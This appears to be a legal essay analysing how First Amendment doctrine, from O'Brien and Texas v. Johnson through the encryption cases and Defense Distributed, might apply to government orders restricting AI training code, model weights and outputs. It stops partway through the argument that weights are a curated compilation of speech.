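# First Amendment limits on government control of AI code and model weights

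## What the First Amendment protects and how courts test a government order

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts hold the President and federal agencies to the same limit and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, state and local governments. Both individuals and corporations can invoke it. A company that trains AI models publishes research, writes programs and sells the use of its models, all of which involves words or something close to words. It is harder to say how much protection each activity gets. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the law on releasing a trained model unclear.

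Some people want the government to have such control. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that highly capable models could endanger public safety, and that developers should release the most advanced ones only after the government is satisfied that they are safe. Talk of outright bans had begun by July 2026, when Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), a hostile commentary, described early moves to stop Americans from using Chinese models.

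### Code, weights and outputs

A spam filter small enough to print shows what a model consists of. Its programmer has written two lines of Python, a common programming language:

```python
def spam_score(exclamation_marks, links):
    return w[0] * exclamation_marks + w[1] * links + w[2]
```

The function refers to three numbers, which sit in a separate file:

```
w = [0.83, 2.41, -1.97]
```

Those numbers came from training, not from anyone's choice. The programmer gathered thousands of messages that people had already sorted into spam and not spam, started from arbitrary values, and ran a program that adjusted the values until the scores matched the sorting. After training, the filter runs on arithmetic. A message with two exclamation marks and one link scores 0.83 × 2 + 2.41 × 1 − 1.97 = 2.10, which is above zero, so the filter marks it as spam. A message with no exclamation marks or links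 scores −1.97, so the filter lets it through.

The two lines of Python are source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A colleague could learn from them how the filter works and criticise it in print. A processor cannot run them directly, so other software translates them into object code, a machine-readable version that hardly anyone reads. The three learned numbers are the model weights, and the formula that uses them is the architecture. The score of 2.10, or the verdict "spam", is the output. A large language model outputs text and may have trillions of weights.

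With only three weights, a reader can still see that a link counts for about three times as much as an exclamation mark. Nobody can read the weights of a large commercial model this way, and Mark and Scher build their legal argument on that difference. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them. It probably doesn't protect the weights, which they see as instructions to a machine and closer to object code. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's outputs are speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is a government that decides which answers an AI may give. An order against "the model" could therefore apply to the algorithms, the weights or the outputs, and a judge will want to know which the government means.

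How people access a model also matters. As Vagle describes the American industry, frontier AI developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers, and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and usually retrain it. An order to a company to shut off its API takes effect at once. After weights are published, there may be nobody left to order, because the developer loses control at the moment of publication, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government that wants to stop an open-weight model from spreading therefore has a strong reason to act before release, which is also when courts are most suspicious of restrictions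 on speech.

### From the order to the test

Judges ask what the order restricts, whether that is speech or conduct, whether the rule applies because of what the speech says, and whether it operates before or after publication. The answers determine which legal test applies, and the choice of test very often decides the case.

Written and spoken words are speech, so a research paper is too. Actions are harder to classify. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to accept that any act becomes speech merely because the person doing it wants to express an idea. But the Court has protected some acts that communicate, including students wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War and black protesters sitting down in a whites-only area. Under the test the Court restated in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), an act is expressive conduct if the person intended to convey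 a particular message and those who saw the act would very likely have understood it. The same physical act can therefore be expressive in one case and not in another. The Court gave the example of a tired man who drags a flag through the mud without meaning to express anything, even though he knows that people will take offence. By the same reasoning, a company that copies its weights from one data centre to another would have trouble claiming that it was expressing anything, while a researcher who posts weights so that others can study them has at least the beginnings of an argument.

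The label matters because the *Johnson* Court said government has "a freer hand" in restricting expressive conduct than in restricting words. The government loses that advantage if the harm it is trying to prevent lies in the message, and it must then justify its rule as it would a rule against words.

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of the topic, idea or message. A rule that looks neutral on paper is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. A rule that draws the line by subject on its face is content-based even if the government had good intentions. A rule that favours some speakers over others is treated the same way if that preference reflects a preference about content. For example,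 a statute forbidding papers on how to remove a model's safety training would be content-based on its face, but a fire code for data centres would not be, even if every building it covered housed an AI company.

Courts presume that content-based rules are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. *Reed* shows how demanding this test is even when the stakes are low. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let residents put up "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit, but limited signs directing people to a church service to six square feet and required their removal within an hour after the event. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the town had a compelling interest in its appearance and in traffic safety. It still struck down the sign code because large ideological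 signs clutter a street as much as small directional ones, so the town could not claim that it needed stricter limits on directional signs. An AI rule that forbade one laboratory from publishing a method already printed in textbooks would be open to the same objection.

Rules aimed at something other than the message face intermediate scrutiny, and *O'Brien* supplies the test. David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966 to persuade others to oppose the war, and the government prosecuted him under a statute against knowingly destroying such cards. The Court held that a rule of this kind survives if it meets four conditions:

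1. The rule lies within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

O'Brien lost on all four parts of the test. Congress has the power to raise armies. The cards helped the draft system run by proving registration, listing the number a local board needed to find a man's file, and carrying a reminder to report a change of address. The statute covered destruction in private as well as in public, so it was aimed at the loss of cards rather than at protest. The Court saw no more precise way to preserve the cards than to ban their destruction.

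Justice Harlan joined the opinion but added a reservation that could matter for software. He thought courts should still consider a First Amendment claim in the rare case where an "incidental" restriction passes the test but entirely prevents a speaker from reaching a significant audience that the speaker could not otherwise lawfully reach. O'Brien could have expressed his view without burning his draft card. A developer barred from releasing weights can still write about the model, so the reservation helps the developer only if the weights convey something that a description of them cannot.

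Courts also apply a stronger presumption against a prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, than against punishment afterward. The Pentagon Papers case illustrates why.

### One fire under two rules

Both tests can apply to the same act, as flag burning shows. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to prosecute people who break other laws while desecrating the American flag. The same day, Jan Carey, an Army veteran, burned a flag in protest in Lafayette Park, across from the White House. Prosecutors charged him under two park regulations, one against fires outside designated places and one against fires that damage property or endanger the public.

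The park fire rules in *United States v. Carey* illustrate the *O'Brien* test. The government may regulate federal parks, and it has a substantial interest in protecting them from fire. That interest is unrelated to expression, because someone who burned a pile of newspapers in the same place would break the same rules. The restriction is modest, since the rules permit fires that threaten nobody in designated areas or receptacles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not go through the test's four parts one by one, but it foresaw no serious constitutional difficulty in applying neutral fire rules to a dangerous fire that also carried a message.

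Texas had made it a crime to mistreat a flag in a way that the actor knows will seriously offend onlookers, and sentenced Gregory Lee Johnson to a year in prison for burning one outside Dallas City Hall in 1984. Because the offence depended on the reaction to the message, the U.S. Supreme Court did not apply *O'Brien* and used its most exacting scrutiny instead. Texas argued that it was preventing breaches of the peace, but no disturbance had occurred and another statute already covered that danger. Its other interest, preserving the flag as a symbol of national unity, concerned what people express and could not justify the conviction. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court explained that a city may punish a flag burner under an ordinance against outdoor fires, but not under one against dishonouring the flag.

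The executive order had pointed prosecutors to "content-neutral laws" as a way to charge flag burners, and police at the scene discussed the order while deciding what to do with Carey. But there was also evidence that the fire was dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Executive Order Banning Flag-Burning Jeopardizes Flag-Burner's Prosecution for Illegal Fire Lighting* (2026) reproduces the judge's description of a trail of alcohol from the flag to a plastic bottle, with bystanders close by and nothing at hand to put the fire out. Chief Judge Boasberg held in January 2026 that the regulations covered the fire, but that Carey had shown enough to investigate whether the government would have prosecuted him if not for his speech. Prosecutors moved to drop the charges before he got an answer, as CBS News reported in *DOJ moves to drop charges against man who burned U.S. flag*.

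So officials can still violate the First Amendment by using a valid rule to punish a speaker. Courts can examine motive more easily here than in *O'Brien*, where the Court declined to use a few members' statements as grounds for striking down an otherwise valid act of Congress. Hundreds of legislators may vote for a statute for different reasons, while an executive order comes from one President and may include a written statement of its purpose.

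### The orders a government might give an AI developer

Six kinds of government act raise these questions for AI, and they do so at very different points in the analysis.

- Banning a paper. The government forbids a researcher to publish particular findings. These are words, and the ban comes before publication.
- Classifying research. An agency declares a whole field of technical work secret, including work done in private laboratories. Mark and Scher favour such a scheme, and concede that the government could defend it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.
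- Licensing a release. A developer needs approval before it trains a model, publishes the weights or opens an API. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of this, as an administrative procedure. Vagle would build First Amendment safeguards into any licensing regime for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.
- Seizing a company. The government takes over the business. It need not forbid a single sentence, so the company must first show that free speech has anything to do with it.
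- Ordering a model changed. The government tells a developer what its model must say, refuse or value, which raises the problem of compelled speech. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out a model's values runs into the First Amendment.
- Punishing refusal. A company declines a demand or criticises a policy, and then loses a contract or lands on a blacklist. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that few clear limits govern the power to sanction AI companies. The legal form of the complaint is a retaliation claim, and it resembles Carey's.

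### Power and rights

A company resisting any of these orders may also argue, separately from the First Amendment, that the President had no authority to give it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the President's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, so a court can strike down an order for lack of authority even if it restricts no speech. Congress can fix that defect by passing a statute, but it cannot fix a First Amendment violation that way. Jackson (1952), concurring in *Youngstown*, explained that the President's authority is greatest when Congress has approved the act, and that if a court still finds the act unconstitutional, it usually means that the federal government "as an undivided whole lacks power". For example, after Johnson won his flag-burning case, *Texas v. Johnson*, Congress passed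 its own flag-protection law, and the Supreme Court struck that down too, in *United States v. Eichman* (1990), according to the introduction to an edited text of Brennan's opinion in *Johnson*.

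## Deciding whether source code is speech: Bernstein, Junger and later cases

A programmer who publishes source code starts from a better position in court than someone who burns a flag, who has to show that the act carried a message, because code is already a piece of writing. But code can also operate a machine. American courts had to consider both features in the 1990s, in lawsuits over encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. At the time, the State Department listed encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and body armour, and required a licence to export it. Three people who wanted to publish encryption programs sued, and AI developers now cite their cases.

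### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five prints source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied within three weeks that the rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same source code, and the department told him the disk was covered as a "defense article". He appealed twice inside the department, lost both times, and sued.

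In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government without deciding whether source code is speech. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the code together with its comments, which are notes for human readers that a computer ignores. In a footnote, he declined to say whether code without comments would qualify, and described source code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

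Karn argued that the *O'Brien* test was for conduct and that his disk was pure speech, so the restriction had to survive strict scrutiny. Richey answered that the test depends on the government's reason for a rule, whatever form the speech takes. The government gave its reason in a declaration by the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets keep their messages from the United States. That concern had nothing to do with any idea in the code, so Richey applied *O'Brien*.

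Karn's strongest argument was that the restriction achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the algorithms from the Internet and other sources. He also said some were weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey refused to examine this argument because he thought the President had made a foreign-policy judgment that the spread of these products was harmful, and that a court should not test it. He also thought the department could reasonably treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn conceded that using the code from the printed page took more time and effort. Both sides agreed that the disk could not encrypt anything until a user wrote some additional instructions, converted the whole program into object code and typed a command.

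*Karn* is one trial judge's decision, and it binds no other court. The court of appeals sent the case back in 1997, after the government had changed its policy, and did not reverse Richey, according to the government's later brief to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. But a government lawyer defending an order against AI software would want to use the same reasoning, because it lets the government win even if the software is speech. The judge assumes that the First Amendment applies, finds that the government is worried about what the software does, and accepts the government's word on the danger.

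### Bernstein's Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper in English and in two short programs in C, a common programming language. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, and the department said he needed one for the programs. A year later he asked about five items separately: the paper, each of the two programs, and two sets of instructions in English. The department listed all five as defense articles. It reversed its decision on the English texts only in June 1995, four months after he sued.

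In April 1996, in *Daniel J. Bernstein vs. United States Department of State et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused the government's request to dismiss the case. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel found it "disquieting" that the State Department had apparently treated an academic paper as a munition for nearly two years. By then nobody disputed that the paper was speech, so the argument was over whether the programs were too.

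The government called Bernstein's source code conduct. Relying on *Texas v. Johnson*, the flag-burning case, it argued that a working encryption program is not meant to convey any particular message. Judge Patel replied that courts use the *Johnson* test only when there are no spoken or written words, and Bernstein had written Snuffle down. She found "no meaningful difference" between a high-level programming language, the kind people normally write programs in, and German or French.

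Judge Patel reasoned that the programs were speech even though they also performed a function. Recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are often purely functional, and they are speech. Music punched into a player-piano roll is also speech, although the roll directs the instrument and no musician reads it. On the government's reasoning, she wrote, words would stop being speech as soon as they enabled someone to make lasagne. She found some further support in copyright law, which treats programs as literary works, but warned against taking that analogy too far.

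Patel also remarked that even object code "operates as a 'language'", since it is only a translation of the source code. Her footnotes were more cautious. One left open whether low-level languages are speech, and another classed machine language, which object code consists of, as low-level. Bernstein had submitted only C code, and at the end of the opinion Patel stressed that she had decided only that source code is speech and that the court could hear the case. Her comment on object code was therefore an aside with no force as precedent.

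Patel doubted that *O'Brien* was the right test for speech rather than conduct, and used it only to check that Bernstein's claim was not frivolous. She had some support from the Justice Department's own lawyers, who had concluded in a 1978 memorandum that the arms rules on technical data were aimed at communication and so required a stricter test than *O'Brien*. In December 1996 and August 1997, she struck down two successive versions of the licensing rules as prior restraints.

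A panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, affirmed her decision two to one in May 1999. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes the central passages. The majority compared cryptographers who write source code to mathematicians who use equations and economists who use graphs. It said source code allowed cryptographers to express a method with a precision they would struggle to achieve otherwise. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. The majority answered that source code "is not meant solely for the computer", because people also write it for other people to analyse.

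The panel expressly gave no opinion on whether object code is protected, since Snuffle involved no object code. Secondary accounts disagree on this point, and Mark and Scher write incorrectly that the panel found object code unprotected because it communicates with a machine. The majority also said that it was not holding all software to be expressive, and thought that much of it surely was not.

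### How Bernstein ended

The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of its judges (en banc). The court scheduled argument for March 21, 2000, but the larger group never heard the case because the government changed its encryption rules again in January. On March 3, Bernstein asked the court to send the case back to Patel so that she could consider the new version, and the Ninth Circuit did so in April, according to the index of filings kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group that represented him.

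Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and amended his complaint. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, backed away from several of them. He assured Patel, for example, that researchers working together at a conference did not have to e-mail the government every time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because of such assurances, without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. According to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), she wrote that he could come back if the government made a concrete threat against him.

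The government won the final judgment, after relaxing or disclaiming most of what Bernstein had objected to. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post written at the time, complains that officials had softened the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Sources give different reasons for the judgment. The case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of his own to sue over. His website, cr.yp.to, says that the case was not ripe, meaning that he had sued too early. These amount to much the same thing here, since nobody was threatening to enforce the rules against him. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, and Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case, but both accounts are wrong.

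That leaves *Bernstein* with much less authority than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion and never replaced it, so the opinion binds no court, even in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. Patel's rulings, like Richey's, are those of a single trial judge. Lawyers can quote the reasoning in any of these opinions, and judges can adopt or ignore it.

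### Junger, and the test that follows protection

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. By then the Commerce Department ran the licensing scheme, and its rules counted posting on the Internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. The department told him in July 1997 that the rules covered four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, including its encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained the restricted software.

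In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means" by which people share ideas about programming. The court reversed a trial judge, who had ruled that source code was unprotected because its functional side overshadowed its expressive side. The government had accepted that programmers and scholars can use source code to convey ideas about cryptography. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate with each other.

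For Martin, what code can do mattered at the next stage, when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. He pointed to intermediate scrutiny, drawing on *O'Brien* and on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a Supreme Court case about cable television. *Turner* requires the government to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will directly and materially reduce them. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence so far did not show whether it did in this case.

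The court held that Junger's code was protected but did not rule on whether he could post it. The government had just amended its rules, so the court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Junger could challenge the new version.

Even so, *Junger* is the most authoritative of the three encryption cases. It is a published appellate decision that was never withdrawn, and it binds federal trial courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Courts would apply intermediate scrutiny under either *Junger* or *Karn*, but the two cases differ on how much the government must prove. In *Karn*, Judge Richey refused to consider the argument that foreigners already had the code. Under *Turner* that argument is central, because banning something already in circulation may not reduce the harm at all. If the government ordered a laboratory to take down a training program that thousands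 of people had already copied, the outcome could depend on which approach the judge followed.

Courts still cite *Junger v. Daley*. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a challenge to the federal law against breaking digital locks, the court cited it for the point that code can be speech. In *CDK Global v. Brnovich*, a supplier of software to car dealers argued that an Arizona law on access to dealers' data would force it to write code. The company relied on *Junger*, but a federal trial court in Arizona found that the case did not support its position.

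### Code that only gives orders

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, set an outer limit on treating code as speech in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that gave customers signals for when to buy and sell currency futures. Their advertising promised that customers could make money by following the signals without using their own judgment. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of those markets, accused the sellers of fraud and of failing to register as trading advisers. The sellers argued that requiring them to register before publishing advice violated the First Amendment.

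Although the signals were words, the court upheld the registration rule as applied to them. The sellers had marketed Recurrence as a system for customers to obey mechanically. Customers who used it that way did not have to understand or weigh anything before acting on "buy" or "sell", so none of the usual reasons for protecting speech applied. The decision depended heavily on how the sellers had marketed the program, so it would not cover someone who published the same trading method for readers to study.

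A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the same court considered code that people did read. The code was DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley's magazine, *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, had posted it online in both source and object code as part of its coverage of DeCSS. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools for getting around such protection.

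The court in *Corley* distinguished *Vartuli* by separating the audiences that a program can have. The court in *Vartuli* had considered only the computer and the user. Instructions to the computer are never protected, but communication with the user may be if the user is meant to think about what appears on the screen. The *Corley* court added a third audience, other programmers, who read the code to learn how it works. It held that code conveying information to them is speech even if it can also run.

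Corley still lost, because the judges found that the statute was content-neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that it targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, much as a law might target skeleton keys, rather than the information the code conveyed to readers. They were also struck by how easily publication could lead to harm, since a person who reads ordinary instructions still has to decide to carry them out, while anyone who downloaded DeCSS could unlock a film with a few clicks. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program and from knowingly linking to other sites that offered it.

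The dispute over 3D-printed guns raised the same problem for files that can be used to make a physical weapon. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether the export rules applied, and the company sued in 2015. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company post the files while the case went on. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It thought that any harm to national security from releasing them would be permanent, while the company could still publish them later if it won. Judge Edith Jones dissented and, as Rozenshtein notes, cited *Corley*. She regarded the files as speech and the government's action as a prior restraint.

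The government settled that case in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but a group of states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the arrangement. The Fifth Circuit's decision does not resolve whether a gun file is speech, but it shows that a court can keep code offline without deciding that question. A company that wants to release software quickly may in practice lose at this early stage. The majority's reasoning about irreversible release would easily apply to open-weight models.

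### Kerr's padlock

Orin Kerr, a law professor, thought that the reasoning in *Junger* would cover far too much. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes at length, he pointed out that everything is an expressive means of conveying information about itself. An inventor who wants to explain a new padlock could write a description, but it would work better to hand over a padlock and let the other person take it apart. By the same logic, robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. If an object or an act becomes speech because it efficiently conveys how it works, nothing counts as conduct.

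The objection seriously weakens one part of *Junger*. Martin had called source code the "most efficient and precise means" of communicating ideas about cryptography, but a padlock conveys how padlocks work just as efficiently. A court that protects code for that reason alone has no principled basis for denying padlocks the same protection.

Patel had already given a better reason in *Bernstein*, which was that source code is written in a language whose vocabulary and grammar its readers share. A programmer who reads Snuffle understands what Bernstein wrote, including his mistakes, as a musician understands a score. Source code is more like an engineering drawing of a padlock than the padlock itself. Someone who dismantles a padlock learns from it, but the locksmith has not written anything to them. A magazine that prints the drawing is speaking, even though a reader with a workshop could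 build the lock from it. Reading Snuffle also differs from Kerr's example of the bank robber, because the robber actually robs the bank, while reading the code doesn't encrypt anything.

This reply is limited because a compiler, the software that turns source code into object code, can build this lock in seconds, so source code is closer to the finished device than any drawing is. That strengthens the government's case for regulating it, as *Corley* illustrates. The reply is also weaker for code that fewer people can read. Specialists do sometimes work through object code to find out what a program does, but they are then much more like the person with the dismantled padlock. Kerr's objection largely succeeds for object code, and even fewer people can read model weights.

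Rozenshtein would go further and treat code as speech only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role. That is hard to reconcile with *Junger*, where the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge for letting function overshadow expression. Courts outside the Sixth Circuit are free to adopt Rozenshtein's test, but they would have to weigh expression against function too early. The same file may teach one person and serve as a tool for another, and a judge would have to decide which use mattered more before the government had offered any evidence of danger.

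### A working rule for judges

A judge could draw a fairly simple rule from the decisions that still stand, starting with the particular code and its intended audience. Source code that programmers read to learn from or criticise is speech, even if it also runs, but code probably isn't speech if it only drives a machine or gives instructions that a customer is supposed to follow without thinking.

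If the code is speech, the level of scrutiny depends on why the government wants to restrict it. Strict scrutiny applies if the rule is aimed at the ideas in the code, and intermediate scrutiny applies if it is aimed at what the code does when it runs. Under intermediate scrutiny, *Junger* requires the government to produce evidence of a real harm that the rule would reduce. If the rule requires permission before publication, the law of prior restraint also applies.

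Suppose an engineer at an AI company posts a training program online, with comments explaining a new method, and the government orders it removed. The program is speech under *Junger* and *Corley*. If officials object that it explains how to train a dangerous model, they are objecting to what it tells people, and the order must survive strict scrutiny. They can argue for intermediate scrutiny if their concern is that anyone can run the program to produce such a model. Most real orders would involve both concerns, and the government would naturally emphasise the second.

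The common shorthand "code is speech", which EFF used again in a 2026 statement opposing export controls on Anthropic's models, misdescribes the cases in two ways. First, no appellate decision still in force holds that all code is speech. Rozenshtein's narrower version of *Bernstein* is more accurate: "Just because something is code does not mean that it is not speech." Second, the phrase suggests that a programmer who establishes that code is speech will win, but Corley established this and the court still ordered him to keep DeCSS off his website.

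## Deciding whether model weights are speech

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether model weights are speech. In the year's biggest AI case, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully blacklisted Anthropic. Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won* reports that she also found a violation of the company's First Amendment rights. The violation was retaliation against a critic, so she did not need to decide whether weights are speech.

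Export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and some people responded that the models themselves are speech. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a 2026 blog post, attributes this view to the lawyer Preston Byrne, among others, and objects that the government already regulates many things that are speech. EFF also opposed the controls, but it accepts that AI models raise new questions. The first judge to rule on weights will have to reason from decisions about other software and from a debate among lawyers that took shape in 2024.

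### The newest test for code

Any such judge would now have to consider *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Defense Distributed, the company behind the printable pistol, challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give gun-printing files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers.

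Judge Krause rejected the company's argument that all computer code is protected expression. She held that whoever claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. If the code is purely functional, the First Amendment does not apply, and the law does not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny. To decide whether code is protected, judges should consider its form (source or object, for instance), how people use it, who is sending it to whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

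Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain which of its files the law covered or what they communicated. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, provided judges find their code expressive. A developer suing over weights would be wise to say in its first filing who studies them and what those people learn.

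The test may not last. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code that shows further signs of expressiveness, and argues that the appeals courts disagree. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but filed a brief on November 25 after the Court asked for one. The justices had not yet said whether they would take the case. If they do, their ruling on code could also settle the test for model weights, even if it doesn't mention AI.

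### The argument that weights only run a machine

Rozenshtein argued against First Amendment protection for model weights in April 2024 by comparing two pictures, one of a toy model's source code and one of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. He concluded that people use weights to make a computer perform inference, which means applying a trained model to a new input, and not to communicate with each other.

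Later that year he wrote *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* for Lawfare with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. The article adds that a training run, rather than a person, produces weights, and that no person can read them, so people have almost no influence over what the raw numbers might communicate. On this view, weights fail both halves of the test for expressive conduct, because nobody designs them to carry a particular message that anyone looking at them would understand.

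That may be the wrong test. In *Bernstein*, Judge Patel refused to apply it to source code because it is meant for acts without words. A court can apply it to weights only after deciding that weights are not a kind of writing, which is the point in dispute. But the argument does not depend on the test. Patel treated source code as speech because programmers write it in a language they share with their readers. Model weights, even the three numbers in the spam filter, are not part of any such language.

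Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same result in *Securing the Weights* by weighing function against expression. They argue that weights are predominantly functional, so sharing them is conduct, although they sympathise with the view that people have a right to receive what a model produces. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that someone might steal or misuse. This does little to show that sharing weights is conduct, since an unpublished novel is also a valuable asset that someone might steal.

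Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, which expresses something as a whole but has purely functional parts, such as elevator shafts and foundations. They admit that a critic could use the comparison against them, because a language model's function is to produce expression and the two are hard to separate. They still classify weights as functional, because engineers don't discuss trillions of parameters one at a time the way cryptographers could discuss Snuffle line by line.

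Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. It would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or else to take precautions that are probably impossible for a model with openly released weights. They argue that even if weights have some expressive content, a rule like this needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, because it is aimed at what the model can do. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But they do not claim that weights lie wholly outside the First Amendment, and they agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

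### The argument that weights are a compilation of speech

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, prompted this debate in February 2024 when it asked for comments on models whose weights are widely available. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) states flatly that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

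The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, was more careful, conceding that weights are not code and comparing them to a huge database that only machines can read. It also admitted that this might matter, since earlier courts had relied on the fact that some people can read source code. But it thought weights were arguably more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect an enormous body of human language or imagery, and a person who "reads" them with the right program gets expressive content back.

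That last step depends on what the model produces, and so on the rights of its users. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, defends the weights themselves. He separates algorithms, which are instructions, from the data that the instructions work on. Algorithms generally deserve only intermediate scrutiny in his view, which is also where *Junger* pointed for source code. Weights are data, and he thinks that those of a language model deserve strict scrutiny. His reasoning has four steps:

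1. A language model learns from text, which is speech.
2. People choose the text and decide how much each part of it counts, which is editorial judgment.
3. A curated collection of other people's speech is itself speech.
4. Speech does not lose its protection when someone encodes it as numbers.

Paradis limits the argument to language models. He assumes that a model trained on moves in the game of Go or on protein folding would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

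The third step comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate content, and an industry group sued. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither appeals court had properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole. To guide the lower courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others", and she applied this to platforms that use algorithms to enforce their own rules on a massive scale.

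The decision's reach is open to argument. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, reads it narrowly in its piece *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression*, and stresses that governments may still regulate curation if they have a valid interest.

The first two steps are sound, and they rebut the claim that people have almost no influence over weights. As Paradis points out, researchers have written many papers and doctoral chapters, including some of his own, on the judgments involved in choosing training text. A developer who published the chosen text as a collection would have a strong First Amendment claim under *Moody*, copyright aside.

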